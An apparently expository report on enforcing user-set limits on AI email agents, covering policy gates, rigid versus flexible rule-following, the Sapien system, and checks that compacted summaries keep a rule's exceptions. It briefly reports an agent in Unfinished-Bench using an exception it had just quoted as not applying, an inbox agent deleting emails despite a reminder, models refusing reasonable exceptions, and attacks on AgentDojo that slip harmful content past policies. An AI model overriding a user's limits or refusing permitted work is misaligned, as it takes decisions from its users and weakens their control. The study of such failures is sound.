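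JevAct is a weaker gate. It sends a suspect change back to the agent for revision at most twice, then lets the next proposal through without checking it. If its code crashes, it reports no violation. It can therefore remind the agent of a rule but can't guarantee that the agent follows it. A user who wrote "Don't email anyone" would probably want the gate to fail closed, blocking any email that a check hasn't cleared.

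No gate guarantees that the code matches what the user meant. Palumbo and colleagues assume that it does, and their guarantee does not cover harmful actions that the policy permits. The Policy Machine test shows that a mismatch can go unnoticed. Under the first export, the engine gave the expected answer to all 390 requests, including 23 that it should have refused or referred to the application. Habib and colleagues had worked out the expected answers from the compiled rules without accounting for the conditions stored with the permissions.

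Even code that translates a rule perfectly checks only that rule. In JevAct's labelled test, 42 of the 101 incorrect changes passed every compiled question, because the questions describe the company's policy, not the customer's request. Similarly, if a user asks the agent to report a dripping tap and it emails the landlord about a broken window instead, a gate that allows emails about repairs will let the message through.

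## What flexibility is lost when preferences become fixed records?

A gate can enforce the email rule exactly as the user wrote it and still hold an email that the user wanted sent. The user had ordinary weeks in mind when typing those two sentences. A human assistant would probably depart from them in an unusual week, but a record applies the same way every time. Better translation would prevent some wrongly held emails, such as those held because the compiler dropped an exception, but not those held because the user's own wording didn't fit the situation.

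### Rules that fit their purpose badly

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalisation that stands in for a purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it excludes some fifteen-year-olds who would drive well and allows some seventeen-year-olds who drive badly. A rule is over-inclusive where it covers cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive where it misses cases within it. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule is both, because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog but not a bear.

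Suppose the email rule is meant to stop outsiders from receiving messages the user would regret. The rule then applies to some messages the user wouldn't regret and misses some that they would.

| Email | Under the rule | Fit with the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| "Thanks, received", to a supplier | Needs approval | Over-inclusive: the user would have nothing to regret |
| A report of a burst pipe, to the landlord's emergency plumber | Needs approval | Over-inclusive: the user would want it sent at once |
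| "The boiler broke when I tried to fix it myself", to the landlord | Allowed | Under-inclusive: the user may have to pay for the boiler |

In Schauer's account, people make rule-based decisions only if they follow the rule even when breaking it would better serve its purpose. Someone who drops the rule whenever that happens is treating it as a rule of thumb.

Schauer notes that an official who admits a guide dog despite a no-dogs rule seems to claim less authority than one who extends the rule to bears, although he adds that this depends on which kind of official error one fears more. The reverse is true for an AI agent, because relaxing the ban on outside emails lets it do more on its own, while extending the ban makes it ask for approval more often. If a developer lets a model correct a badly fitting rule, it is safer to let the model add a request for approval than remove one.

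### Vague terms

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but its wording doesn't settle whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Hart argues that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. Logic alone can't decide these cases, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding them.

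An email about a dripping tap is clearly "about repairs". It is less clear whether the phrase covers mould on the bathroom ceiling or a request for a smoke alarm that the flat never had. The user's phrase leaves such cases to whoever reads the email. A developer who replaces it with a list of keywords makes the automatic check consistent, but decides those cases before seeing the emails.

*Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts an objection to Hart by another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller. Fuller imagined a truck in perfect working order used as a memorial. In ordinary speech the truck is a vehicle, but Fuller argued that we can't know whether the rule covers it until we ask what the rule is for. If he is right, even the core of a word's meaning depends on the rule's purpose.

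The boiler email is a similar case. It is plainly about repairs, so even a more careful definition of "repairs" would let it through. A thoughtful assistant would show it to the user first because it contains an admission.

### Cases nobody foresaw

Suppose the user is on a long flight when a neighbour emails that water is coming through the ceiling. The agent reports this to the landlord, whose automatic reply says that he is away and that tenants should email his emergency plumber. The plumber is outside the company and is not the landlord, so the agent has to wait for the user to land and approve the email.

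The user could add an exception for the plumber afterwards, but no list of exceptions would be complete. McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, calls this the qualification problem. Crossing a river in a rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other, and someone can always think of another condition. The plumber exception would also have to require that the automatic reply is genuine, that the neighbour has not already called someone, and that the plumber does not demand payment in advance.

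McCarthy's answer, circumscription, lets a program assume the normal case, as Reiter's default rules do. The program assumes that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has, so it concludes that a boat can cross a river unless those facts imply that something prevents it.

McCarthy illustrates the idea with a puzzle about getting six people across a river in a small boat. An irritating solver proposes a bridge because nobody has said there isn't one, while a sensible solver assumes there is none. McCarthy warns that someone at a real river should treat that assumption only as a hypothesis. A cautious program might look for more facts before carrying out its plan.

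The user could write a clause like "You may contact anyone our landlord names for urgent repairs, unless something is wrong." It is short and covers cases that nobody listed. But the agent can only use the facts it has to judge whether something is wrong. If it has no record of the landlord's usual address, it can't tell that the automatic reply came from a fraudster. As with the unknown cost of a repair, treating "unknown" as "no" could let the agent email someone it shouldn't.

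### Details the user never gave

A model might fill empty fields in a record with details the user never gave, such as "plumbing, heating, electrics" as the type of repair under the landlord exception and £200 as the maximum cost. Anyone who read the record later would assume the user had chosen these limits, and the gate would hold an email about a broken window because the list does not include glass.

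Even officially drafted wording can be more exact than its purpose requires. Schauer cites *United States v. Locke*, a Supreme Court case about a law that required people to file a document "before December 31", which he considers an obvious drafting error. The plaintiffs filed on 31 December, and the Court held them to the literal deadline. An invented limit of £200 could bind a user just as strictly, although the user never chose it.

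The record format that Datla and colleagues use gives some protection because its evidence field stays empty unless the source clause names a specific piece of evidence. Their system can also use a language model to judge whether each rule has an objective pass-or-fail test. The model judged 58.8% of 427 rules testable, including 85.7% of those from the US health privacy rule but only 33.3% of those from the EU AI Act. A programmer would probably have to add something that is not in the text to turn the other two-thirds of the Act's rules into exact tests.

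For the email rule, the software could leave "type of repair" and "maximum cost" empty and treat an empty field as no extra limit. This would match the user's sentence, but the gate would still need a way to identify emails about repairs.

### The user's effort

Users can keep invented details out of a record by filling it in themselves, but people make mistakes when they write rules in a fixed form. Most of the relevant research is on home automation and phone apps, where services such as IFTTT ("If This Then That") let users link a trigger to an action. According to *InstructableCrowd* (2019), Huang and Cakmak found in 2015 that IFTTT users do not always understand how triggers and actions work, which causes errors in their rules.

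The difference between an event and a state can cause confusion. *Situated Live Programming for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) notes that users expect different behaviour from each, as in "If it is past 6pm, then turn the light on". If the trigger is an event, the light comes on once, at six, but if it is a state, the light might come back on whenever somebody switches it off during the evening. *Language and Temporal Aspects* (2023) points out that the "if, then" form does not distinguish between the two, and that this causes particular trouble when a rule joins several triggers.

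A user might enter the approval exception as "If I approve a draft, then send it." This turns an exception that only lifted a ban on sending into an instruction to send. If the system treats approval as an event, the agent sends the email immediately, even if the user meant to add an attachment first. If it treats approval as a lasting state, the agent might send the same email again next month.

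These studies are only indirect evidence about limits on an email agent, but exceptions probably make such rules harder to write. The user also has to find errors afterwards. When the gate holds the email about the window, the user can see that something is wrong but may not know that a list of trades is the cause. Correcting the list takes more work, and so does every later change to the rule.

### Exact wording can be rigid too

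Pinning the user's sentences avoids invented fields, but a model can apply exact words as rigidly as code does. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave 303 people and 13 language models ten short scenarios in which following a stated policy could be unreasonable. Each scenario had six versions, which broke the policy to different degrees. Most people were willing to make an exception in these cases:

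| Stated limit | Case | People who made an exception |
|---|---|---|
| A friend says to pay no more than $10 for flour | The flour costs $10.01 | 92.3% |
| Drivers must stop at a red light | Someone has fainted on the pavement ahead | 83.3% |
| Welfare benefits have an income threshold | The family earns one dollar too much | 79.1% |
| Customers may return shirts only in original condition | The shirt was torn when it arrived | 72.7% |
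| Deliveries must stay within a set radius | The address is 0.01 miles outside it | 59.6% |

The models nearly always refused. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations of scenario and version, and less often than Google's Gemini models, the most flexible group, in 48 of them. People also considered the size of the breach. Most would deliver 0.01 miles outside the delivery radius, but 90.6% refused to deliver 15 miles outside it. The models tended to refuse in both cases.

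Suppose the landlord is in hospital and his daughter is looking after the flat. Most people would probably email her about the dripping tap without asking the user, but a model that reads "our landlord" as literally as these models read "$10" would ask first.

In the inbox experiment, by contrast, an agent deleted emails despite a reminder not to. The results may differ because the flour question put one clear policy in a short prompt, whereas the inbox agent had to keep following a limit through a long session. The models in the flour study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

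The study's format probably makes the models' rigidity look more harmful than it would be in practice. Each question required a yes or no, so neither people nor models could check with the friend. When GPT-4o refused to buy the flour, it recommended telling the friend about the price. An agent that could send that message would cause a short delay instead of a missing birthday cake.

Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step only slightly reduced the average difference between its refusal rates and people's, from 45.3 percentage points to 40.6. Further training helped more. When DiSorbo and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 50 people's explanations for each of several scenarios, the difference fell from 42.6 points to 15.9. On scenarios outside its training, the difference was 23.6 points.

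This kind of training moves a model towards what most participants would do. A user who means a $10 limit literally is like the 7.7% of participants who refused to pay the extra cent, and might be worse off with the trained model.

*From Literal to Liberal* (2025) proposes prompting the model, rather than training it, to work out the user's goal, classify the kind of rule, compare the outcomes of its choices and justify its decision. Such a prompt would give the agent a reason to email the landlord's daughter, but the user could no longer tell from the rule alone which emails the agent would send.

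### Why a user may want the rigid version

Predictability is often the reason for having a rule. If the agent never sends an unapproved email to a client, the user does not need to check the sent folder for one. An agent that made exceptions would take away that assurance, even if nearly all of them were sensible.

Schauer thinks people often overstate the value of predictability, and he gives more weight to two other reasons for rules. One is that rules can prevent more errors than they cause. Following a rule produces some silly results, but people allowed to depart from it will sometimes misjudge which results are silly. He compares the two kinds of error by multiplying how often each occurs by the harm it does.

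Schauer's other reason is that rules allocate power. He considers a police officer who may not listen in on a suspect without a court order, except in certain emergencies. Even if the officer had good grounds for another exception, Schauer would hesitate to let the officer create it, because that would revise the rule instead of applying it. Likewise, the user who wrote "unless I've approved the draft" kept a decision for themselves, and an agent that sends an unapproved draft takes over that decision, even if the draft is excellent.

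Schauer also expects people who can reconsider the limits of their own role to decide, more often than not, that they should have more power. An AI agent made a similar decision in one run described in *Unfinished-Bench* (2026). When it could not make a payment by the normal route, it quoted the words limiting an exception to other cases, then used the exception anyway. A single run with a small model is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

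In Schauer's view, American courts often take a middle course. They follow a rule unless a quick "peek" at the possible reasons against it reveals a very strong one. An email agent could take a similar peek before it follows the rule. If the result looked badly wrong, as with the burst pipe, the agent could send the user an urgent question instead of overriding the rule.

### How much work do agents lose?

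Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, measured the downsides of strict enforcement with current models. Sapien checks an agent's tool calls against a new policy for each task. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes code that specifies which sequences of tool calls the agent may make. When Sapien blocks a call, it returns an explanation to the agent.

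Agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 short tasks with Sapien than without it, depending on the model. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks, an agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash had a success rate with Sapien within 4% of its rate without it.

Some failures came from details the policy's author could not have known. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database had "London Luxury". Another rejected a change to the user's rent because it was a standing order in the request but a single payment in the system. The policies also sometimes left out a tool the agent needed to find information.

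Whether an agent recovered depended on which step the gate blocked. On the longer tasks, the agent resolved 84% of blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 blocked calls led to a later call that the policy allowed, and the agent failed 11 of the 20 tasks in which a block occurred. Most of those blocks stopped the action that would have completed the task, such as changing a payment or sending an email, and the agent had no other way to do it. The email rule controls this kind of action, so if the gate wrongly holds a repair email, the agent can't finish the job another way without evading the rule.

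A more detailed policy does not have to be more restrictive. Tiffany and colleagues also tested a plain list of permitted tools, which had to allow or forbid the email tool for a whole task. When a user asked the agent to carry out an emailed to-do list, the tool list's author left out the email tool for fear of leaks, so the agent could not send a reply that the to-do list called for. Sapien allowed email only to the person who sent the to-do list. On the longer tasks, agents completed more work with Sapien than with the tool list.

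### Keeping the source sentence beside the record

Checking a record against its copy of the user's exact words can reveal an invented detail. For example, the phrase "about repairs" would show that the user never excluded broken windows.

The developer has to decide what the model may do after such a comparison. If it may release the email because the sentence seems to allow it, the gate is only as reliable as the model's reading of that sentence. Letting the model only suggest a correction to the user preserves the guarantee, but the email about the window then has to wait for the user.

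The sentence doesn't cover the emergency plumber, so it can't show what the user would have wanted in that case.

### A model's judgement on one term

Sapien's policies can send a single yes-or-no question to a language model when code can't check a condition. For a request to summarise a file and email the result to Alice, code can check the file and the recipient. The model then receives only the file's text and the proposed email, and judges whether the email faithfully summarises the file.

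The landlord exception could work in the same way:

```
if the only outside recipient is the landlord's address        # code
   and MODEL("Is everything in this email about repairs?",
             subject, body) answers "yes":                     # model
    ALLOW
otherwise follow the general rule
```

An email with a report about the tap and a request for lower rent might pass the question "Is this email about repairs?" but should fail the version above, which includes "everything". A developer who adds that word decides a case the user left open, so the user should be able to see the question.

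In this design, code limits the damage a wrong answer can do. Let *M* be the set of emails whose only outside recipient is the landlord. As before, *A* is the set of approved drafts and *L* the set of repair emails to the landlord, so *L* lies within *M*. The gate permits only *A* if the model always answers "no", and *A* ∪ *M* if it always answers "yes". A mistaken or manipulated model could let through an email about rent to the landlord, but never an unapproved email to a stranger.

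Tiffany and colleagues tested a worst case in which an attacker controls the agent and every such question receives a "yes". The policies still ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 62% to 85% of those on Toolathlon. About four-fifths of the AgentDojo attacks that got through depended on meaning, which code could not check. In these attacks, the attacker usually put the harmful content in a file or message that the agent was allowed to write.

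The user gains flexibility but can't be certain how the model will interpret one word. The model may give different answers to similar emails, and it may read the question too literally, as with the rent payment. The delay is small by comparison, as these questions added between 1.4 and 3.5 seconds to an average AgentDojo task.

### Rules completed during the task

Some permissions depend on information that the agent finds only after it starts work. If a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, nobody can write an exact policy until the agent has read the list. Sapien's initial policy allows the agent to fetch only the page with the list and leaves a gap, which Tiffany and colleagues call a deferred hole. After the agent fetches the page, the language model writes a further policy for the tasks on it, and the gate enforces that policy for the rest of the work.

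This could help with the burst pipe if the user had said, "If there's an emergency at the flat, follow the instructions on our landlord's website." The initial policy would allow the agent to read that page. If the page named a plumber, the added policy could allow one email about the leak to the plumber's address. The user would not have to know in advance who the plumber was.

But the user would no longer know in advance whom the agent might email, and anyone who could edit the landlord's page could add a recipient. Tiffany and colleagues accept this because the user has chosen to rely on the page, much as if its contents were part of the request. The user therefore needs to choose the source as carefully as the rule. A page that the landlord controls is a better source than an automatic reply that anyone could imitate.

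Filling a gap took an average of 74 to 196 seconds, depending on the model. That delay would be acceptable for a leak but annoying for a routine reply. Sapien also writes each policy for a single task, using only the user's request. For the email rule to apply every day, the software would have to include both sentences with each new request or enforce them in a separate gate.

### Asking the user

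Asking the user can resolve any doubtful case, including one that nobody foresaw, and it leaves the decision with the person who made the rule. But the agent has to wait for a reply, so the user can't be certain the work will be finished on time.

Sapien returns blocked calls to the agent because Tiffany and colleagues did not want users to have to enforce the policy themselves. They suggest a separate confirmation step for high-stakes actions, such as a large bank transfer. They also propose that a future version ask about vague requests before writing the policy. Currently, if the user says "reply to Bob" and the inbox has emails from two people called Bob, the policy allows a reply to either.

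A useful question to the user about the email rule would include the full draft, the recipient and the reason for the hold. A reason such as "This goes to the landlord's emergency plumber, who isn't covered by the landlord exception" lets the user decide quickly. A user who is told only that a policy blocked the email first has to work out why.

The agent also needs a plan for when the user can't answer. During the flight, it could email a colleague about the leak, because the rule does not restrict messages within the company. The colleague could not approve the draft for the user, but could phone the plumber.

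### Hard limits and mild preferences

Whether a wrongly held email is acceptable depends on the harm that the limit prevents. Let *p* be the probability that the user would not want an email sent, *H* the harm if it goes out anyway, and *B* the cost of holding an email that the user did want sent. Following Schauer's comparison of frequency and harm, holding the email is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or:

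*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If sending a client the wrong contract would do 1,000 times as much harm as a delay, the agent should hold the email even if the chance that the contract is wrong is only 1 in 500. If both would do equal harm, the agent should hold it only when the user is more likely than not to object.

A mild preference has a small *H*. Suppose the user also says, "Keep emails to our landlord short." A gate that held every message over five sentences would usually cause more trouble than a long email. The model can instead read the preference as text and weigh it against the need to explain a complicated leak. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that rigid behaviour may be preferable for limits where an exception could have serious legal consequences or affect many people.

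The wording of a limit often doesn't reveal how strict it is. A friend who says "no more than $10" may be giving a rough guide or may have only $10 to spend. A record could have a field for strictness, but if a model guessed the entry, it would be adding another detail the user never gave. The software would do better to ask the user once, when it stores the rule.

Strictness can also vary within one rule. The ban on unapproved outside emails protects the user from mistakes that may be irreversible, while the landlord exception mostly spares the user unnecessary questions. The harm from wrongly holding a repair email, *B*, is usually small but rises sharply when a pipe bursts.

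## How can software compare a summary's rules with the original text?

A model that rewrites a rule for storage gives no warning when it drops an exception. Software can detect the omission only by comparing the stored version with the user's original wording.

The comparison needs a copy of the original, and a developer who has that copy could pin it instead. Comparison is therefore most useful where pinning isn't enough, such as when a gate needs the rule as a record, the model keeps its own notes, or a summary contains a paraphrase that conflicts with the pinned sentences.

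### The steps of a comparison

1. Extract the rules from the user's messages and from the stored version.
2. Pair each original rule with its stored version.
3. Compare the two versions.
4. If they differ, restore the original words, ask the user or stop.

Software can lose an exception while extracting a rule from the original text, before the comparison begins. *Lost in Context Compaction* used models to extract constraints from GitHub issues (requests and problem reports for software projects) and a script to check that each extract appeared word for word in the source. This check catches rewording, but not a constraint that has been cut short. For example, "Don't email anyone outside the company" is an exact quotation from the email rule, but it leaves out the exception. If the software compared a summary with that extract, it would treat a total ban as correct. It is safer to extract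 whole sentences, along with any neighbouring sentence on the same subject.

The software also has to identify the original rules before compaction. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) tested this on instruction files from public software projects. When LLMLingua-2, a tool that shortens text by deleting words, cut the files to a tenth of their length, only 2% of the safety rules survived. A pattern search that put recognisable rules back afterwards raised this to 60%, but it missed rules without a signal word such as "never", for example "The patient is allergic to penicillin." A system that labelled the rules before shortening anything kept 80%.

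Software can easily pair a stored rule with the original text when the rule includes the identifier of its source sentence, as in the records of Habib and colleagues. A free-form summary has no identifiers, so the software has to match rules by subject. It should treat both sentences of the email rule as one unit. Otherwise, it could pair "Don't email anyone outside the company unless I've approved the draft" with its exact copy in the summary, find no difference, and overlook that the landlord sentence is missing from the summary.

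Software also needs to compare each new summary with the user's original words, not with the previous summary. If the first summary dropped "about repairs", comparing the second summary with the first would not reveal the omission.

### Differences in wording

The simplest comparison lists the words that differ. It would reveal that "about repairs" is missing, but it would also flag every harmless change of phrase. A similarity score doesn't solve this problem. One common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. With equal weight on both texts, the score is:

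score = 2 × (number of shared words) / (total words in both texts)

The email rule has 21 words. The two stored versions below have 19 each.

| Stored version | Shared words | Score | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original without "about repairs" | 19 | 0.95 | Loosened |
| "Get my approval for each draft before emailing anyone outside the company, except for repair emails to our landlord." | 8 | 0.40 | None |

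With any pass mark between 0.40 and 0.95, the check would accept the loosened rule and reject the faithful one. Zerhoudi and colleagues use ROUGE-L only for records of past events, which an agent can safely summarise loosely.

Software can instead search for key terms, such as "unless", "approved", "landlord" and "repairs". This would catch the loss of "about repairs" and accept many paraphrases, but it doesn't check how the words relate. For example, "Don't email our landlord about repairs unless I've approved the draft" contains all four terms, but it requires approval for the emails that the user wanted sent without asking and no longer requires it for emails to anyone else.

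Zerhoudi and colleagues measured how often a key-term test misses such changes. Two people reviewed a sample of 100 results. Of the rules the test had counted as preserved, they judged 28% to be weaker than the originals, mostly in files that had shrunk to a tenth of their length. These rules had kept the important words but lost a qualifier. For one compaction method, the share of rules preserved was 71% according to the automatic test and 41% according to human judgement.

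People also find it harder to judge a partly changed rule than a missing one. The reviewers agreed on 96% of cases when they only had to decide whether a rule was preserved or lost, but on 85% when they could also choose intermediate labels such as "weakened".

### Knowledge Triage's verifier

Zerhoudi and colleagues built Knowledge Triage, a memory system that sorts each line of an agent's stored knowledge into constraints, procedures, beliefs, preferences or past events. It copies constraints unchanged and compresses most other material. A verifier then reduces each constraint to a negation and an object phrase, and searches the compacted text for them. If they are missing, the system restores the original constraint or marks the result as unsafe.

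For the email rule, the negation would be "don't" and the object phrase would probably be "anyone outside the company". A stored version shortened to "Don't email anyone outside the company" contains both, so it would pass the check as the paper describes it, even though both exceptions are missing. The original without "about repairs" would also pass.

This weakness matters less in Knowledge Triage because the system doesn't paraphrase constraints. The main danger is that it runs out of space and cuts off a whole rule, which the verifier is good at catching. The verifier made 27 restorations in the main test, an average of 0.46 per compaction. In a few files, constraints and procedures nearly filled the permitted space. For those files, the system marked the result unsafe 28% of the time and kept every constraint the rest of the time. Without the verifier, it reported that it had kept every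 constraint in those files when it had dropped an average of 57% of them. A developer who used the same verifier on paraphrased rules would need a stricter test.

The verifier can also fail to check an exception at all. By default, the classifier treats a line as a constraint if removing it could make some action unsafe. Removing the landlord sentence only makes the agent ask more often, so if that sentence is on its own line, the classifier would probably label it a preference. The system may shorten or merge preferences, and the verifier doesn't check them. When the system cut files to half their length, it kept every constraint but only 51% of preferences.

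### Why entailment needs testing both ways

An entailment model is a classifier that predicts whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It can recognise a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. Swapping the two texts can change the result, so the developer has to decide which comes first.

"Never email outside the company" forbids every outside email. The running rule forbids only those not in *A* ∪ *L* (the approved drafts and the landlord repair emails). The total ban forbids everything the running rule forbids, so it entails the running rule's ban. A test that checks only whether the stored rule entails the original ban will pass the total ban, even though both exceptions are gone. The reverse test catches the change, because the original doesn't forbid sending an approved draft.

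As before, let *P* be the set of outside emails that the stored version permits.

- The stored ban entails the original ban if *P* ⊆ *A* ∪ *L*, which means that nothing has become looser.
- The original ban entails the stored ban if *A* ∪ *L* ⊆ *P*, which means that nothing has become tighter.

Both hold only if *P* = *A* ∪ *L*, so that the two versions permit exactly the same emails.

| Stored version | Does it entail the original ban? | Does the original ban entail it? | Result |
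|---|---|---|---|
| "Never email outside the company." | Yes | No | Tightened |
| The original without "about repairs" | No | Yes | Loosened |
| "Don't email our landlord unless I've approved the draft." | No | No | Both |
| "Get my approval for each draft before emailing anyone outside the company, except for repair emails to our landlord." | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |

Some published checks test entailment in only one direction, from the stored text to the original. Chen's check for pinned rules requires the compacted text to entail each rule. Zerhoudi and colleagues likewise count a constraint as preserved if its stored version entails the original. Both checks can detect when a ban has become looser, but not when it has lost an exception.

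The same one-way test can miss a stored permission that has lost its limit. "You can answer the landlord's emails yourself" entails "You can answer the landlord's emails yourself when he isn't asking for money," so the first would pass as a summary of the second.

Tools that check summaries for factual consistency usually work in the opposite direction, checking whether the source supports each statement in the summary. A summary that keeps only the first sentence of the email rule passes, because the source contains that sentence word for word. In *Slipstream*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out that such tools have no contradiction to detect when a summary omits something. In their tests of programming and web-research agents, omissions accounted for about 90% of the failures that compaction caused. They also criticize these tools for treating every fact in the source as equally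 important. A tool that required every fact would reject any useful summary, and a less strict one might pass a summary that lacks a fact the agent needs. Comparing only the extracted rules largely avoids this problem, because the summary can leave out anything else.

The software should also combine a rule and its exceptions into one statement before testing entailment, because in ordinary logic the landlord sentence would contradict the ban instead of making an exception to it. The result would be "The agent may not email anyone outside the company unless the user has approved the draft, or the email goes to the landlord and is about repairs."

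### A language model as judge

A large language model can compare two versions directly, but its answer depends on the exact question. *Lost in Context Compaction* used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each summary still contained the user's constraint. The model was to answer yes if the constraint was present, "even if paraphrased or shortened", and no if the summary had omitted it or weakened it so much that an assistant couldn't recover it.

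A person who labelled 50 of the summaries without seeing GPT-5.4's answers gave the same label every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from another company, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 98.5% of 1,985 summaries. The human sample is small enough that a judge that was wrong 5% of the time would still get all 50 right about 8% of the time. But the agreement between the two models suggests that the question was clear.

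The question was only whether the constraint was present, so "Get approval before emailing outside the company" could count as a shortened form of the email rule even though it omits the landlord exception. The instructions also mention weakening but not tightening, so "Never email outside the company" might pass too. The high agreement is therefore good evidence that the judge can detect a missing rule, but not that it can detect a missing exception.

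Chen's judges agreed much less. Three models from different families judged whether the compacted text still entailed the rule in 81 results, and each pair agreed on between 62% and 83% of them. One model answered "dropped" every time. It still matched the majority vote 78% of the time, because the majority judged the rule missing in 63 of the 81 cases. When most rules are missing, two judges can agree often even if one of them can't distinguish between the cases.

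A simple keyword search agreed with Chen's main judge on 83% of results. The disagreements did not change Chen's conclusion that agents break rules that compaction has removed. When labels were decided by majority vote, agents broke the rule in none of the 18 cases where it survived and in 40% of the 63 where it didn't. Some wrong labels may not change an average over many cases much, but a user whose landlord exception has been removed needs the judge to be right about that one rule.

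More specific questions would probably help. For the email rule, the software could check whether the stored version still lifts the ban for approved drafts, whether it still does so for repair emails to the landlord, and whether it does so for any other email. It could also test both versions on sample emails, which avoids comparing the wording.

### Translating a record back into prose

To compare a record with the original text, software can turn the record's fields back into a sentence. Habib and colleagues used this method, which they call a back-translation check, on their access rules. A fixed template wrote each rule in English, including its condition if the record had one. A language model then read the result beside the source sentence and the two sentences before it, and judged whether the source stated that rule. Five simple checks that didn't use a model looked for other signs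 of a misreading, such as a source sentence that contained "must" or "may" but had produced no permission or duty.

The whole process flagged 75 of the 714 sentences (10.5%) for a person to review. The flagged sentences included 26 of the 31 with errors, along with 24 that had minor problems and 25 that were correct.

The check did much worse on dropped conditions, missing three of the four. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the method has an obvious weakness here. If the record of the student registration rule has lost its deadline, the template produces "Students may register", and a judge could reasonably mark this as stated in the source.

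An email record that had lost its landlord exception could pass for the same reason. The template would produce "The assistant must not email anyone outside the company unless the user has approved the draft", which is almost exactly what the user typed. Habib and colleagues also tell the judge that a source may state several rules and that the written rule needs to match only one of them. This prevents false alarms, but it also means the judge doesn't check for omissions.

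Habib and colleagues also inserted 650 errors into correct policies, and the judge found 94.6% of them. None of the six kinds of error removed a condition. The kind most similar to losing "about repairs" replaced a resource with a broader one, such as a patient's whole record instead of only the patient's medical identifier, and the judge found 90.8% of these errors. A model may notice a wrong word more easily than a missing clause.

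Adding a second judge helped only a little. A judge model from another family found 24 of the 31 real errors. Together, the two judges missed four errors, while the better judge alone missed five. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have missed only about one of the same errors. The second model mostly failed on the same sentences as the first, so adding more judges may not solve the problem of lost conditions.

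A reverse check would search the record for each part of the source. Palumbo and colleagues run checks in both directions on the policies that a model writes for FORGE. Their coverage check tests whether every requirement in the text has at least one rule in the code, and their faithfulness check tests whether the source justifies each rule. A total ban on outside email should fail the faithfulness check, because the user never asked for one.

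Coverage can still miss a lost exception if the developer counts a whole sentence as one requirement, because a single rule about outside email would satisfy that requirement. The developer therefore has to list the ban, the approval exception and the landlord exception separately. It is unclear how well the two checks work in practice. Yu and colleagues point out that the work on FORGE doesn't report how often the checks find defects.

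### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

Slipstream uses an agent's behaviour to test a summary. When the context gets too long, the agent keeps working from the full text while another model writes the summary. A judge then compares the summary with the steps the agent took in the meantime. It checks whether the summary preserves the agent's plan and the facts and constraints those steps relied on. If not, the system corrects the summary before the agent starts using it.

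In one failure that Chen and colleagues found, ordinary compaction lost an exception. An agent had to remove calls to a function from one file but keep them in another. After it finished the first file, the summary included an instruction to remove the function everywhere. The agent followed it, and the program's tests failed. An agent with the full text would have left the second file alone and started testing, so a judge could have seen that the summary contradicted that next step.

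With Slipstream, agents solved up to 8.8 percentage points more tasks than with ordinary compaction. In the programming tasks, the agent took an average of 3.7 steps while the other model wrote the summary. Of the errors that affected the agent's behaviour, 88% first appeared within that period.

The method works less well for limits that apply only occasionally. If the agent spends its next four steps sorting invoices, none of them will show that the landlord exception is missing. The loss will show only when a tap starts to drip, perhaps a week later. A ban is also hard to see in an agent's behaviour, because obeying it often means doing nothing. Comparing the summary directly with the original text doesn't depend on what the agent does next.

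### How many flags are false alarms?

Even a fairly accurate check can produce more false alarms than real findings if most rules are intact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user has 40 stored rules and a rewrite has altered two of them. The check detects 80% of altered rules and wrongly flags 5% of unaltered ones. On average, it produces these results:

| | Altered rules (2) | Unaltered rules (38) |
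|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Not flagged | 0.4 | 36.1 |

Suppose a check catches 80% of altered rules and wrongly flags 5% of unaltered ones. If two of a summary's 40 rules have been altered, the check will produce on average 1.6 correct flags (2 × 0.80) and 1.9 false ones (38 × 0.05), so more than half of its flags will be wrong. If its mistakes on the two altered rules are independent, it also has a 36% chance of missing at least one of them.

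The developer could add another check with the same accuracy and act whenever either one raises a flag. If the two checks made independent mistakes, together they would find 1.9 of the two altered rules on average but also raise 3.7 false alarms. Results from Habib and colleagues suggest that the real gain in detection would be smaller.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the software does with a flag. If it asks the user about each one, a session with ten similar rewrites will produce about 19 unnecessary questions, and the user may soon start approving them without reading. If the software automatically restores the exact words instead, a false alarm adds only a few tokens, so a developer can make the check much more sensitive.

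### Responding to a mismatch

The right response depends on how the rule has changed and whether the original is still available.

| Result of the comparison | Response |
|---|---|
| The stored rule is looser | Hold every action the original rule covers until the software has restored it |
| The stored rule is tighter | Restore the original, and let other work continue |
| The original has more than one plausible reading | Show the user both versions and ask |
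| The original is missing or doesn't fit | Stop any action the rule might cover, or ask before each one |

The restored words should replace the faulty paraphrase, not sit beside it. If a model corrects the summary, the software has to repeat the comparison, because the new version may contain another mistake.

A stored rule can differ from the original text and still be correct. The user may have changed the instruction since giving it, and restoring the old words would undo that change. Palumbo and colleagues also note that a policy can fail their checks because the source is ambiguous. For example, a model might store "about repairs" as "about repairs to the flat", and only the user knows whether they meant to include the shared hallway.

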